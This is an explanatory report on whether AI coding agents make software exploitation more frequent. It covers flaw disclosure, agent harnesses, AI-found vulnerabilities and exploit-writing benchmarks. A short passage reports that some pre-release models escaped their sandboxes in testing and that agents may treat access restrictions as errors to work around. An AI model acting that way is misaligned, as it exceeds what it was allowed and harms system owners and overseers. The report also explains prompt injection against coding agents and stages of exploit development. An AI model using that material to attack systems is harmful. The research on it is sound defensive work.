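# Do AI coding agents raise the frequency of software exploitation and cyberattacks?

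## Software flaws, exploits and coding agents

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone do what the software's owner did not permit. An exploit is code, or a sequence of actions, that uses the flaw. Criminals and governments use exploits to spy, steal data or lock up an organisation's files for ransom. Writing a new exploit has traditionally taken skilled people a lot of time. Coding agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them read files, run commands and act on the results, can now do part of that work. Whether this makes attacks more frequent depends on which steps between a programmer's mistake and a break-in previously limited attackers.

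### The life of a flaw

Mailroom is a hypothetical program that medical clinics run on their own servers so that patients can send in scanned documents. In 2023 a programmer writes the upload feature and forgets to check one field that the sender controls. Ordinary documents upload normally, but a carefully malformed one makes the server run part of the upload as a program. Running one's own code on someone else's machine over a network is called remote code execution. Attackers prize it because their code can then do whatever Mailroom can do, including read the patients' files.

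Nobody notices the missing check for more than two years. Then, in January 2026, a researcher reading the code spots it, builds a proof of concept (a demonstration, run on the researcher's own copy, that the flaw can be exploited) and reports it privately to the vendor. By custom, the researcher then keeps quiet for a while so that the vendor can prepare a fix. Disclosure policies set the length of this embargo, and at least one influential policy is shortening it. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, will cut its embargo to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026).

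Mailroom's flaw also needs a shared name, which is a number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), authorised organisations, often the vendors themselves, assign the numbers. The rules call for a security impact, so a bug that merely annoys the user should not get a number. Under the same rules, two mistakes should count as a single vulnerability if one does harm only when the other occurs.

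In March 2026 the vendor publishes a patch and the CVE entry goes public. The flaw is now an n-day, meaning it has been disclosed and patched but is still open on every server that nobody has updated. Clinics that install the patch are safe from the flaw, but the others are in some ways worse off than before, because anyone can now compare the old version with the new one and see which check was missing. An attacker does this, writes an exploit, looks for servers still running the old version, and breaches a clinic that had put off the update, copying its records.

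Real flaws can go from report to disclosure much faster. React (2025), the project behind a widely used library for building web pages, published a timeline for a remote code execution flaw of its own. Lachlan Davidson reported it on November 29, 2025, through Meta's bug bounty scheme, which pays outsiders for such reports. Meta's researchers confirmed it the next day, a fix existed by December 1, and on December 3 the project released the fix and disclosed the flaw as CVE-2025-55182, with the maximum severity score of 10. Several other popular toolkits contained the faulty packages, and an application could be vulnerable even if its developers had never used the faulty feature. Help Net Security's *Max-severity vulnerability in React, Node.js patched, update ASAP (CVE-2025-55182)* found no public reports of exploitation at that point, so the flaw was an n-day when it became public.

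If an attacker had exploited Mailroom's missing check before the patch came out, it would have been a zero-day. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of such cases in 2025, defines a zero-day as a vulnerability that someone maliciously exploited before a fix was publicly available. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a story for the news site The Record, instead applies the term to flaws exploited before the vendor knows of them, which would exclude an attack during the embargo. The first definition is more useful because even a diligent owner has nothing to install until the patch is released.

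In 2025, attackers exploited a zero-day in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a package that companies use to run their operations. Charrier and colleagues traced the exploitation back to August 9, weeks before a patch was available, and found suspicious activity from July 10. The time to exploit, which analysts measure from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first known exploitation, was therefore negative.

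The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) may add Mailroom's flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog once it receives evidence of the attack on the clinic. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* lists three conditions for inclusion: a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation in the wild, and a clear remedy such as an update. A published proof of concept or scanning for vulnerable machines is not enough evidence of exploitation. A failed attack is enough, even if the target was a honeypot, a decoy machine set up to attract attackers. The security firm VulnCheck keeps its own, larger list.

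In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to prioritize patches by KEV status, the system's exposure to the internet, how easily the exploit can be automated and how much control an attacker would gain. One reason it gave was that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a three-day deadline for the most dangerous combinations. In those cases, agencies must also check the machine for signs of intrusion, because a patch rarely removes an intruder who is already inside.

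### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot answers in text. If a user asks why Mailroom crashes, it offers an explanation and perhaps some code, which the user has to copy and run before reporting the result. Programmers first used chatbots much as they had used cheat sheets and question-and-answer sites, according to *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a paper on AI in the cybercrime underground. Two changes turned this into agentic coding. Developers trained models to include requests for actions, such as reading a named file, in their output. They then placed the model inside a program that recognises these requests and carries them out.

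That surrounding program is called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the machine. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes through hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a message for the user. The main product is often the code that the agent has written or edited on the user's machine.

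An agent's abilities therefore depend on both the model and the harness. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session would overflow this window, the Codex harness replaces the history with a shorter version that preserves the gist. The harness also supplies the tools and sets their permissions. The same model may succeed at a task in one harness and fail in another, which complicates any statement about what a model can do.

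### Why the loop suits security work

Suppose an agent is given a copy of Mailroom and asked to check whether the upload feature is safe. It reads the code, guesses that a certain field goes unchecked, and sends a test server a document designed to exploit that flaw. The agent then sees whether the server rejects the document, crashes, or runs the command planted in it. Each of these results helps with the next attempt, and if the command runs, the agent has shown that the feature is unsafe. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that finding and exploiting flaws resembles software development in this respect, and agents were already strong at software development. Plenty of other skilled work offers no such check; a lawyer's agent, for example, cannot run a command to learn whether a judge will accept an argument.

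Attackers can also tolerate failure, since an exploit tried on a thousand servers does not need to work on all of them. Zhuo and colleagues base much of their case on the argument that attacks can be profitable even at a low success rate if each attempt costs very little.

However, an attacker gets this quick answer only by testing on a private copy of the software, and some systems are hard to copy. On a live server, a failed attempt may crash the service or set off an alarm. One working exploit proves that Mailroom has a flaw, but an agent that finds none has not proved that Mailroom is safe. A patch that stops one exploit may also leave a nearly identical mistake in another file. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers, who can stop looking after one success.

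### How agents could change the number of attacks

Most obviously, attackers could use coding agents to find Mailroom's flaw before the researcher does, to turn the patch into an exploit, or to carry out the break-in. Attackers have begun using AI in these ways. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI, and Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, describes an AI framework that exploited patched flaws with no human input.

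How many attacks coding agents add depends on what attackers lacked before. Zhuo and colleagues think it was labour. Sophisticated exploits took so much expert time that attackers either concentrated on a few valuable targets or ran generic tools against everybody, and an agent makes a tailored attack on a small clinic worthwhile. Hughes and colleagues describe an underground in which most people already use ready-made tools and bought services, and in which new classes of exploit rarely originate. Someone who can download an exploit gains little from an agent that writes them. The two accounts fit different software, so they conflict less than they seem to. Ready-made exploits exist for popular products, but someone has to write the first one for an obscure program like Mailroom, and that is where an agent would save an attacker the most work.

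Agents can also introduce flaws into software without an attacker's involvement. A clinic's receptionist can now describe an appointment system in plain language and have it running the same afternoon. People call this vibe coding when the user gives little thought to how the code is built. If the agent leaves out a security check, a user who never reads the code will not notice. The effect on attacks depends on how often agents make such mistakes compared with human programmers, how much more software people produce with agents, and whether attackers target that software.

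Attackers can also target the agents themselves through prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide a command in a web page or file that the model may then follow. A chatbot may give a bad answer as a result, but a coding agent may run the command on a developer's machine, with the developer's passwords in reach. Harnesses reduce this danger with a sandbox that keeps commands away from the rest of the machine, but sandboxes can have gaps. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers the command tool that Codex itself provides, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

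An agent may even break into a system that nobody told it to attack. A model told to finish a task can treat an access restriction as one more error to work around, with the same persistence that makes it useful for debugging. Hughes and colleagues mention a few pre-release models that escaped their sandboxes in testing. The victim may be unable to tell this kind of intrusion from a criminal attack.

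Defenders can use the same tools. Mailroom's vendor could have set an agent to work on the upload feature in 2023, before any clinic installed it. Charrier and colleagues expect agents to find unknown flaws and help patch them before attackers arrive. Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build agents that attack, confined to closed and audited test ranges, because they argue that defenders cannot otherwise predict what attacks at scale will look like. But a clinic benefits from a patch only when it installs the update. When a defender finds a flaw and the vendor patches it, a possible zero-day becomes an n-day. If defenders find many more flaws, organisations that update late will have more patches waiting to be installed, and attackers will have more published hints to work from.

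### Four quantities that people confuse

"Cyberattacks are rising" can refer to several different counts, and the Mailroom flaw would affect each differently. The number of disclosed flaws rises by one on the day the flaw's CVE entry is published. The number of distinct flaws exploited rises by one when someone first attacks through it, and later attacks don't raise that count further. If criminals try the exploit on 400 clinics, the number of attacks rises by 400. If 30 of those clinics had not updated and lose data, the number of breaches rises by 30.

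The ratios between these numbers vary. The Oracle campaign involved one or two CVE numbers but, according to Charrier and colleagues, numerous organisations. In other cases a single attack exploits several flaws, because the attacker has to chain them to get through successive layers of protection. Charrier and colleagues warn that chains of three or more inflated the count of exploited flaws in mobile phones. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password causes a breach without exploiting a software flaw.

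The invented figures below show how much the counts can differ. The first row describes an ordinary year in an industry, and each later row changes one thing.

| What happens | Flaws disclosed | Distinct flaws exploited | Attacks made | Breaches suffered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 1,000 | 10 | 4,000 | 100 |
| Defenders' agents search old code | 2,000 | 10 | 4,000 | 100 |
| Attackers' agents write exploits for more of the known flaws | 1,000 | 20 | 4,000 | 100 |
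| Attackers automate their attempts | 1,000 | 10 | 16,000 | 100 |
| Attackers exploit a product that nearly everyone runs | 1,000 | 10 | 4,000 | 300 |

When defenders search old code, disclosures double, but vendors patch the extra thousand flaws and no attacker tries to exploit them. Exploits can increase without more attacks if the same criminals, working the same hours, spread their efforts over 20 flaws instead of 10. Automation quadruples the attempts, but the additional ones hit machines that have already been updated, so the success rate drops from one in 40 to one in 160. In the last row, attackers happen upon a flaw that most of their targets share, without working faster or attacking more often.

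In practice, these quantities affect one another. For example, more working exploits usually leave more machines open to attack. The counts also differ in how complete they are, which is a separate problem from deciding whether AI caused a change in any of them. Disclosures are public by definition, but exploitation is recorded only if someone detects it. Charrier and colleagues think their own figure for routers, firewalls and similar devices is probably too low, because most of these devices cannot run the monitoring software that would reveal an intruder. Better monitoring would raise that figure even if attackers did nothing new. Breach counts depend on reports from victims, and a clinic that never notices its records were copied will not report it.

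## How agents find flaws in software

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers and phones, has more than 30 million lines of code, and few people are qualified to review its most difficult parts. An agent cannot study all of it closely either, so each search starts with choosing where to look. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) describe searches they ran on operating systems, drivers, web applications and firmware, the software built into devices. The details varied with the target, but the steps came in much the same order.

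### From a suspicion to a report

An agent examining Mailroom, the clinics' document program, would first map where outside data comes in, which parts of the program handle it and which open-source libraries those parts use. The upload feature stands out because any patient can send it a file. The agent then considers which mistakes are likely there, such as trusting a length that the sender supplied, and checks the relevant code for them. It tests each suspicion on a private copy of the server until it has a proof of concept or gives up. It rates any flaw it confirms by who could trigger it and what they would gain, then drafts a report with the faulty lines, the proof of concept and often a suggested patch.

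People still direct much of this work. For XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems, Bajaj and colleagues paired parts of the code with types of flaw and had the agent investigate those pairs. Windows drivers needed more preparation because their makers rarely publish the source code. Agents did badly on raw machine code, so the researchers first used a decompiler to turn it into approximate source code that a programmer could read. They also had the agents guess what might go wrong based only on a driver's features, before looking at how it worked. Without that step, the agents focused too much on patterns found throughout decompiled code and sometimes ignored the driver's purpose.

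Even so, most of the flaws the agents suspected in the drivers were not real, and a person still had to sort through them. To cut the number down, the researchers had agents test each suspected flaw with symbolic execution, which treats a program's inputs as unknowns and solves for values that would reach a given line. Many were false alarms because a check elsewhere in the code already blocked the bad input.

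Firmware is harder to test because testing often requires the physical device. In one case, an agent reported blank encryption keys in a Bluetooth product as a flaw. It later examined the device's radio traffic and withdrew the finding because the product never used the code containing those keys. An agent had asked the researchers to buy a radio sniffer to check Bluetooth findings, and suggested brands and models.

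A reported flaw can be a false alarm even when the agent's test of it succeeds. Agents reported more than 200 flaws in about 25 web applications, each with a proof of concept that they had run on a local copy. A second round of agent review halved the list, but the researchers still found many false alarms among the remaining reports. One reported flaw would have exposed passwords for a company's cloud systems, but only to a developer who already had access to the company's credentials.

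### What older tools miss

Security researchers already had automatic ways to search for flaws. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. Google has run one on the Linux kernel continuously since 2016. A pattern scanner, one kind of static analysis tool, searches code for patterns known to be dangerous, without running it. Both tools work well for these tasks.

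That fuzzer nevertheless missed a flaw in the kernel's networking code from January 2022 until March 2026. The flaw appeared only if one thread was sending data while another changed the network configuration, within a very short window. Fuzzers of this kind favour inputs that reach new code, but here the inputs reached nothing new until the two threads collided, so the fuzzer had no feedback to guide it towards the flaw. Bajaj and colleagues' agent identified the related sending and configuration functions and directed the fuzzer to concentrate on them. After the fuzzer triggered a crash, the agent took several hours and many failed attempts to work out the cause.

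A flaw in XNU, Apple's kernel, shows the advantage of reading code over fuzzing it. A programmer had reversed a comparison, so the system reused a block of memory when it was too small instead of when it was large enough. The comment just above stated the correct rule, so anyone who read the two together looking for this kind of mistake could have seen it. A fuzzer would have needed an unusual combination of message sizes to trigger it. Apple shipped the mistake in September 2023 and fixed it in March 2026.

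Pattern scanners have the most trouble with logic flaws, in which each line is fine on its own but the program allows something its owner would forbid. If a developer forgets to check whether a user may open a file, the scanner has no dangerous code to match. The first zero-day exploit that Google attributed to AI-assisted attackers relied on a logic flaw, which The Next Web reports looked correct to every traditional scanner.

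| Method | How it searches | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer | Runs the program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs | Code that the inputs never reach, mistakes that depend on exact timing, mistakes that cause no crash |
| Pattern scanner | Compares the code with known dangerous constructions | Missing checks and violations of the program's own rules |
| Agent | Reads code, forms a suspicion and tests it | Connections across more code than fits in its context window, differences between a test copy and a real installation |

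The last row is surely incomplete, because nobody has a full list of the flaws in any large program to score an agent against. Firefox gives some idea of how many flaws an agent can miss. In early 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried Claude Opus 4.6 on the browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports 22 vulnerabilities found in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated as high severity. Mozilla then tested a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found 271 in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The two searches may have differed in effort as well as in model. Still, two releases are unlikely to have added most of those 271 flaws, so the earlier search probably missed many of them.

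### What agents have found so far

The number of software flaws found by AI agents has risen very quickly. In 2024, Google's agent Big Sleep found a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, and a single find like this was news at the time. In August 2025, the finalists in AIxCC, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source software. By March 2026, Claude had found more than 500, according to Ben Asher and colleagues.

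Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest flaw it described was 27 years old and was in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security.

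The run that found the OpenBSD flaw used under $50 of computing, according to the newsletter Natural 20. That figure understates the cost of finding such a flaw, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The newsletter's figure for FFmpeg, a video-processing library, is more useful because it covers several hundred runs, which cost about $10,000 in total. Those runs found a 16-year-old flaw in a line that automated tools had already scanned five million times. Neither figure appears to include the cost of having people check the results.

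Within about a month, the roughly 50 Glasswing partners had together found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large part of the web, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its staff thought the false alarm rate was better than that of human testers. Outsiders cannot check most of this yet, because the partners searched their own code and have good reasons to keep the details private.

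Anthropic's searches of open-source software are better documented. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 candidates from Mythos Preview, later models of its class and other Claude models. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspicion that nobody has checked. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those to be real.

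That rate is far better than what Bajaj and colleagues achieved on Windows drivers, but the two aren't quite comparable. Drivers come without source code, and Anthropic's rate includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers will probably never fix. The firms also look first at the candidates that seem most serious, so the rate may not hold for the other 31,590. Mythos Preview also overrates the severity of some real flaws. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that it rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 of those, just over two-thirds, as deserving such a rating.

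Patches lag far behind reports of flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed that, as of May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 97. By November it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629. The share with a known patch had doubled to about 12%, but the number without one had tripled. Anthropic probably misses some unannounced patches. It also says several maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly.

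### Reports that waste maintainers' time

Those maintainers, many of them volunteers, were already struggling with a flood of bad AI-written reports. A person can ask a chatbot to find a flaw in a popular project and email the answer in the hope of a reward, without understanding any of it. The maintainer may then spend hours reading the report and trying to reproduce the supposed flaw. Curl, a free data-transfer tool included in many other products, stopped paying bounties to everyone, including honest researchers, at the end of January 2026. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wanted to remove the incentive to send in bad reports.

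An agent that runs its own tests should produce fewer such reports, but only if its operator requires the tests and reads the results. Naveen Sunkavally, who used Claude to find a flaw in the message-handling software ActiveMQ, filters what it finds. VulnCheck quotes him as saying that Claude often turns up interesting things that he wouldn't bother to report. Anthropic has sometimes been less strict. It sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside firm's check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unfiltered findings. In November it also lowered several of its totals after discovering that many of the reported findings duplicated one another.

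The same clutter has reached the places where researchers publish exploits. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck's staff had sorted through more than 17,800 public proofs of concept and write-ups by mid-August, nearly as many as in all of 2025. AI-written fakes now commonly appear after a well-publicised disclosure, but staff most often rejected repositories because they contained no exploit code. Counts of published exploits are therefore a poor guide to how many working ones attackers can download.

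### Why AI-found flaws look more dangerous

The flaws that do survive checking appear to be worse than average. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares disclosed flaws that AI probably found with the rest. Half of the AI-found flaws allowed remote code execution, against 26% of the others, as Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports. The group (GTIG), which tracks attackers for Google, also applied its own risk ratings:

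| GTIG's rating | Probably found by AI | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |

The remaining 3% or so in each column were rated above medium, so AI-found flaws were no more likely than others to reach the top ratings. The columns differ only in their shares of low and medium ratings.

GTIG's explanation is that researchers point agents at sensitive places, such as core infrastructure and the boundaries between ordinary users and administrators. If agents examine remote-access software while people examine photo album plug-ins, the agents' finds will look more dangerous regardless of ability. In TechTarget's *AI-discovered flaws are rarely exploited but pose greater risk* (2026), Kelli Vanderlee, one of the analysts behind the comparison, says that ability matters too, because agents are persistent and good at finding the memory and logic errors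 that static analysis overlooks. Both explanations could be true. Separating them would require giving agents and people the same code, but GTIG's data come from whatever code researchers chose to examine, with or without agents.

Reporting also skews the data. Anthropic has more candidate flaws than it can check, so it checks the critical and high-severity ones before the minor ones. GTIG drew on ledgers like Anthropic's, along with vendors' bulletins and official records, so it can only classify what finders disclose. CVE records have no standard label for AI discovery, so some AI-found flaws must also be in the comparison group.

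In VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026, attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that its researcher Patrick Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). That is 1.3%, roughly the rate for all flaws, so the figures don't show that AI-found flaws are much more attractive to attackers. But 14 cases are too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction, and many of these flaws were so new that attackers had had little time to use them.

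### The BeyondTrust flaw

A research agent built by the company Hacktron AI autonomously found CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in two BeyondTrust products that staff use to control an organisation's machines remotely. The flaw let someone run commands on the system without logging in. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups did so within seven, according to GTIG research recounted in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). The attackers gave themselves greater privileges, copied data and installed malware, including programs that mine cryptocurrency on the victim's machines.

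In this case, a defender found a valuable flaw, and its disclosure led to attacks. Six groups learned of the flaw within a week, when many customers would still have been arranging the update.

Those intrusions can't be attributed solely to the agent. The flaw was already in the product, and an attacker might have found it first and used it quietly while BeyondTrust had no reason to write a patch. Nobody can say how likely that was. The reported details also don't establish that the six groups used AI to write their exploits, or that they would have been slower if a person had found the flaw. GTIG calls the confirmed exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator, not an established trend.

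### Will the surge peak?

Cisco's threat research unit, Talos, expects the surge in newly found flaws to subside. Microsoft's monthly security releases averaged about 100 advisories before June 2026 and reached 1,415 in October. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) attributes most of the increase to models working through decades of old code in widely used products. The stock of old code is finite, and developers can have agents check new code before they release it, so the numbers should fall once the backlog is gone.

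Talos cites format-string flaws as a precedent for a peak in discoveries. These flaws occur when a program uses text from outside as the template for its own output. Carefully written text can then make the program reveal or overwrite its memory. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that researchers recognised the class in 2000 and that discoveries climbed until 2005, then declined. Talos adds that AI has so far found more examples of familiar classes of flaw but no new class. WeLiveSecurity, a security news site, also says discoveries could peak, though it calls this the optimistic view.

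There are some signs that different teams have begun to find the same flaws. VulnCheck mentions a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, which the firm AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Overlap like this can help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws in a program, a second team searching independently finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists. The second team has found 40% of the first team's flaws. If it is equally likely to find any flaw, its 80 are about 40% of the total, which would be 200. In practice, two teams with similar models will tend to find the same easy flaws, so the true total will be higher than this estimate. Isolated cases like the OpenSSL flaw also don't provide the overlap rate needed for the calculation.

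The Firefox results cast doubt on Talos's argument. If Mozilla had stopped at Opus 4.6, it might eventually have concluded that the browser had few flaws left, but a stronger model then found hundreds more. The amount of old code may be finite, but each better model can find more flaws in it, so there could be a new surge after every major model release.

New code also adds flaws. Bajaj and colleagues' SafeLibs project used agents to rewrite 24 widely used libraries in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. The researchers told the agents about past flaws of other kinds and asked them to avoid repeating them. A single search by another agent still found several of these flaws in the average rewritten library. On the other hand, this supports the second half of Talos's argument, since a developer who ran the same search before release would catch at least some of them.

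Format-string flaws are a less reassuring precedent than they seem, because they are a narrow class with a simple remedy. A programmer supplies a fixed template, and a compiler can warn when one is missing. No equally mechanical rule would let a compiler check which patients' records a clinic's receptionist may open. Old format-string flaws also still turn up. In September 2026, 21 years after discoveries of such flaws had peaked, *ATT&amp;CKing TACACS+ to Pwn Your Network via a Pre-Auth RCE* (Jones, 2026) described one more than 25 years old in a program that controls who may log in to a network's equipment. It let attackers run code remotely without logging in.

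Talos's argument works best for one well-maintained program searched repeatedly with the same model. For software as a whole, there is little basis for predicting when the peak will come. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) notes that many open-source projects are only now getting sustained attention, and that part of the rise comes from CVE authorities clearing old backlogs. Disclosures would also continue for some time after discovery slowed. Anthropic reported roughly 650 flaws a month between May and November. If half of its unreported candidates were mistakes or duplicates, the rest would take about two years to report at that pace, even if its models found no more flaws.

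## How agents turn flaws into working exploits, and at what cost

A malformed document would most likely just crash Mailroom, which would annoy the clinic but wouldn't let anyone read the patients' records. To read them, an attacker must control what the program does after the fault, which means working out how it arranges its memory and changing exactly the right part. Operating systems and compilers include defences that make this difficult. One common defence moves a program's code and data to new addresses each time it starts, so an attacker can't know beforehand where anything is. Sandboxes limit what a program can do even after someone has taken it over.

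### From a crash to control

ExploitBench, a test by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security firm Bugcrowd, divides exploit development into 16 capabilities, from triggering a flaw to running any code the attacker chooses. It uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome and several other browsers. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model could trigger the flaws, but only Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could reliably escape V8's own sandbox. Mythos Preview ran code of its choice on 21 of the 41. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on two, according to The Decoder.

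*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) follows one V8 flaw from start to finish. GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, began with a five-line script that crashed a special build for developers but produced only a harmless error on the normal build. The agent found a variation that read slightly more memory than it should have, extended this until it could read any of the program's memory, and finally made V8 run another program. When the researchers switched the usual defences back on, the agent could no longer do it.

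Even full control of V8 gives an attacker control of roughly one browser tab. Taking over the computer requires exploiting a chain of further flaws. SecurityWeek reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, found bugs in Chromium and Firefox but did not build a complete exploit chain on its own.

### What a patch gives away

A patch has to change the faulty code, so comparing Mailroom's two versions reveals the missing check. Security researchers call this patch diffing. It is harder when the vendor publishes only machine code, and it used to be slow work for specialists, which gave users time to update. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. It also cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit.

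Agents might shorten this because comparing the old and new versions gives them a place to look and a way to check their work. An input that crashes the old version but not the new one has almost certainly triggered the patched flaw. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic used this check to grade their own models on recent patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and the Windows kernel. The agents had both versions but no internet access.

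| | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Source code available | Yes | No |
| Flaws that Mythos Preview could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Working exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Working exploits by the next best Claude model | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla publishes fixes in its source code before it releases the updated browser, so attackers can read a fix before ordinary users can install it. For these patches, the median gap was 19 days. Windows users can get an update the same day the patch is published, but even organisations that use Microsoft's automatic patching service typically need a week to offer it to 90% of their machines.

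The Windows results also cast doubt on the common practice of delaying patches for flaws rated unlikely to be exploited. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely.

Neither experiment reproduced a whole attack. The Firefox exploits ran against the engine alone, outside the browser and its sandbox. The Windows flaws let someone with an ordinary account take over the machine, so an attacker would first need access to such an account. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public products.

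It is less certain whether attackers already read patches this way. Greig reports that GTIG calls it only "possible" that attackers find it easier to have AI compare versions, patches and announcements than to search for new zero-days. This uncertainty may be hard to resolve, because investigators can seldom tell from an exploit recovered from an attack how its author arrived at it.

An attacker may not need the patch to build an exploit. Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes an open-source maintainer whose own agents found the exploit from only a rough idea of what an unreleased fix was about, well before the patch was public. This is one anecdote, but if it is typical, keeping the details of a patch vague will give defenders little extra time.

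### Measuring success rates

Agents could exploit some known flaws by 2024. In April, Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois reported that an agent built on GPT-4 had exploited 13 n-days from a set of just 15, or 87%. When the researchers withheld the CVE descriptions, the rate fell to 7%. Most of the flaws were in web software, where an exploit often doesn't require control of memory. Critics objected that exploits for many of the flaws were already public and that the agent could search the web, so it may have copied exploits instead of working them out.

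ExploitGym, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, is much larger and includes a check for copying. It contains 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. An agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw, an input that triggers it and a running copy of the software, but not the patch. To succeed, it must retrieve a secret that it can reach only by running code without permission. A second agent reads the transcript and rejects the attempt if the first agent reproduced a public exploit or used a different flaw.

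Each agent had one attempt at each flaw and two hours to finish. The researchers switched off the standard defences, and the AI companies lifted their safety filters for the test. The researchers then reran the successful cases with the defences on.

| Model | All 898 flaws | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Successes with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 (17.5%) | 20.6% | 20.5% | 6.2% | 45 |
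| GPT-5.5 | 120 (13.4%) | 13.7% | 14.6% | 11.4% | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 (6.0%) | 7.3% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 (1.7%) | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 (1.3%) | 1.9% | 1.1% | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 (0.8%) | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0% | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 (0.4%) | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder to exploit than ordinary programs, but the three best models succeeded about as often on both. That may be because fuzzers found many of the flaws in the ordinary programs, and many crashes found by fuzzers can't be exploited. The kernel was harder for nearly every model. Other processes constantly change its memory, many of its flaws depend on precise timing, and a failed attempt leaves little information about what went wrong.

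The standard defences stopped more than two-thirds of Mythos Preview's exploits and over four-fifths of GPT-5.5's. Real attackers usually face those defences, so the last column is closer to the results they could expect on a well-configured machine. It still overstates those results in one respect, because the agents started with an input that triggered the flaw.

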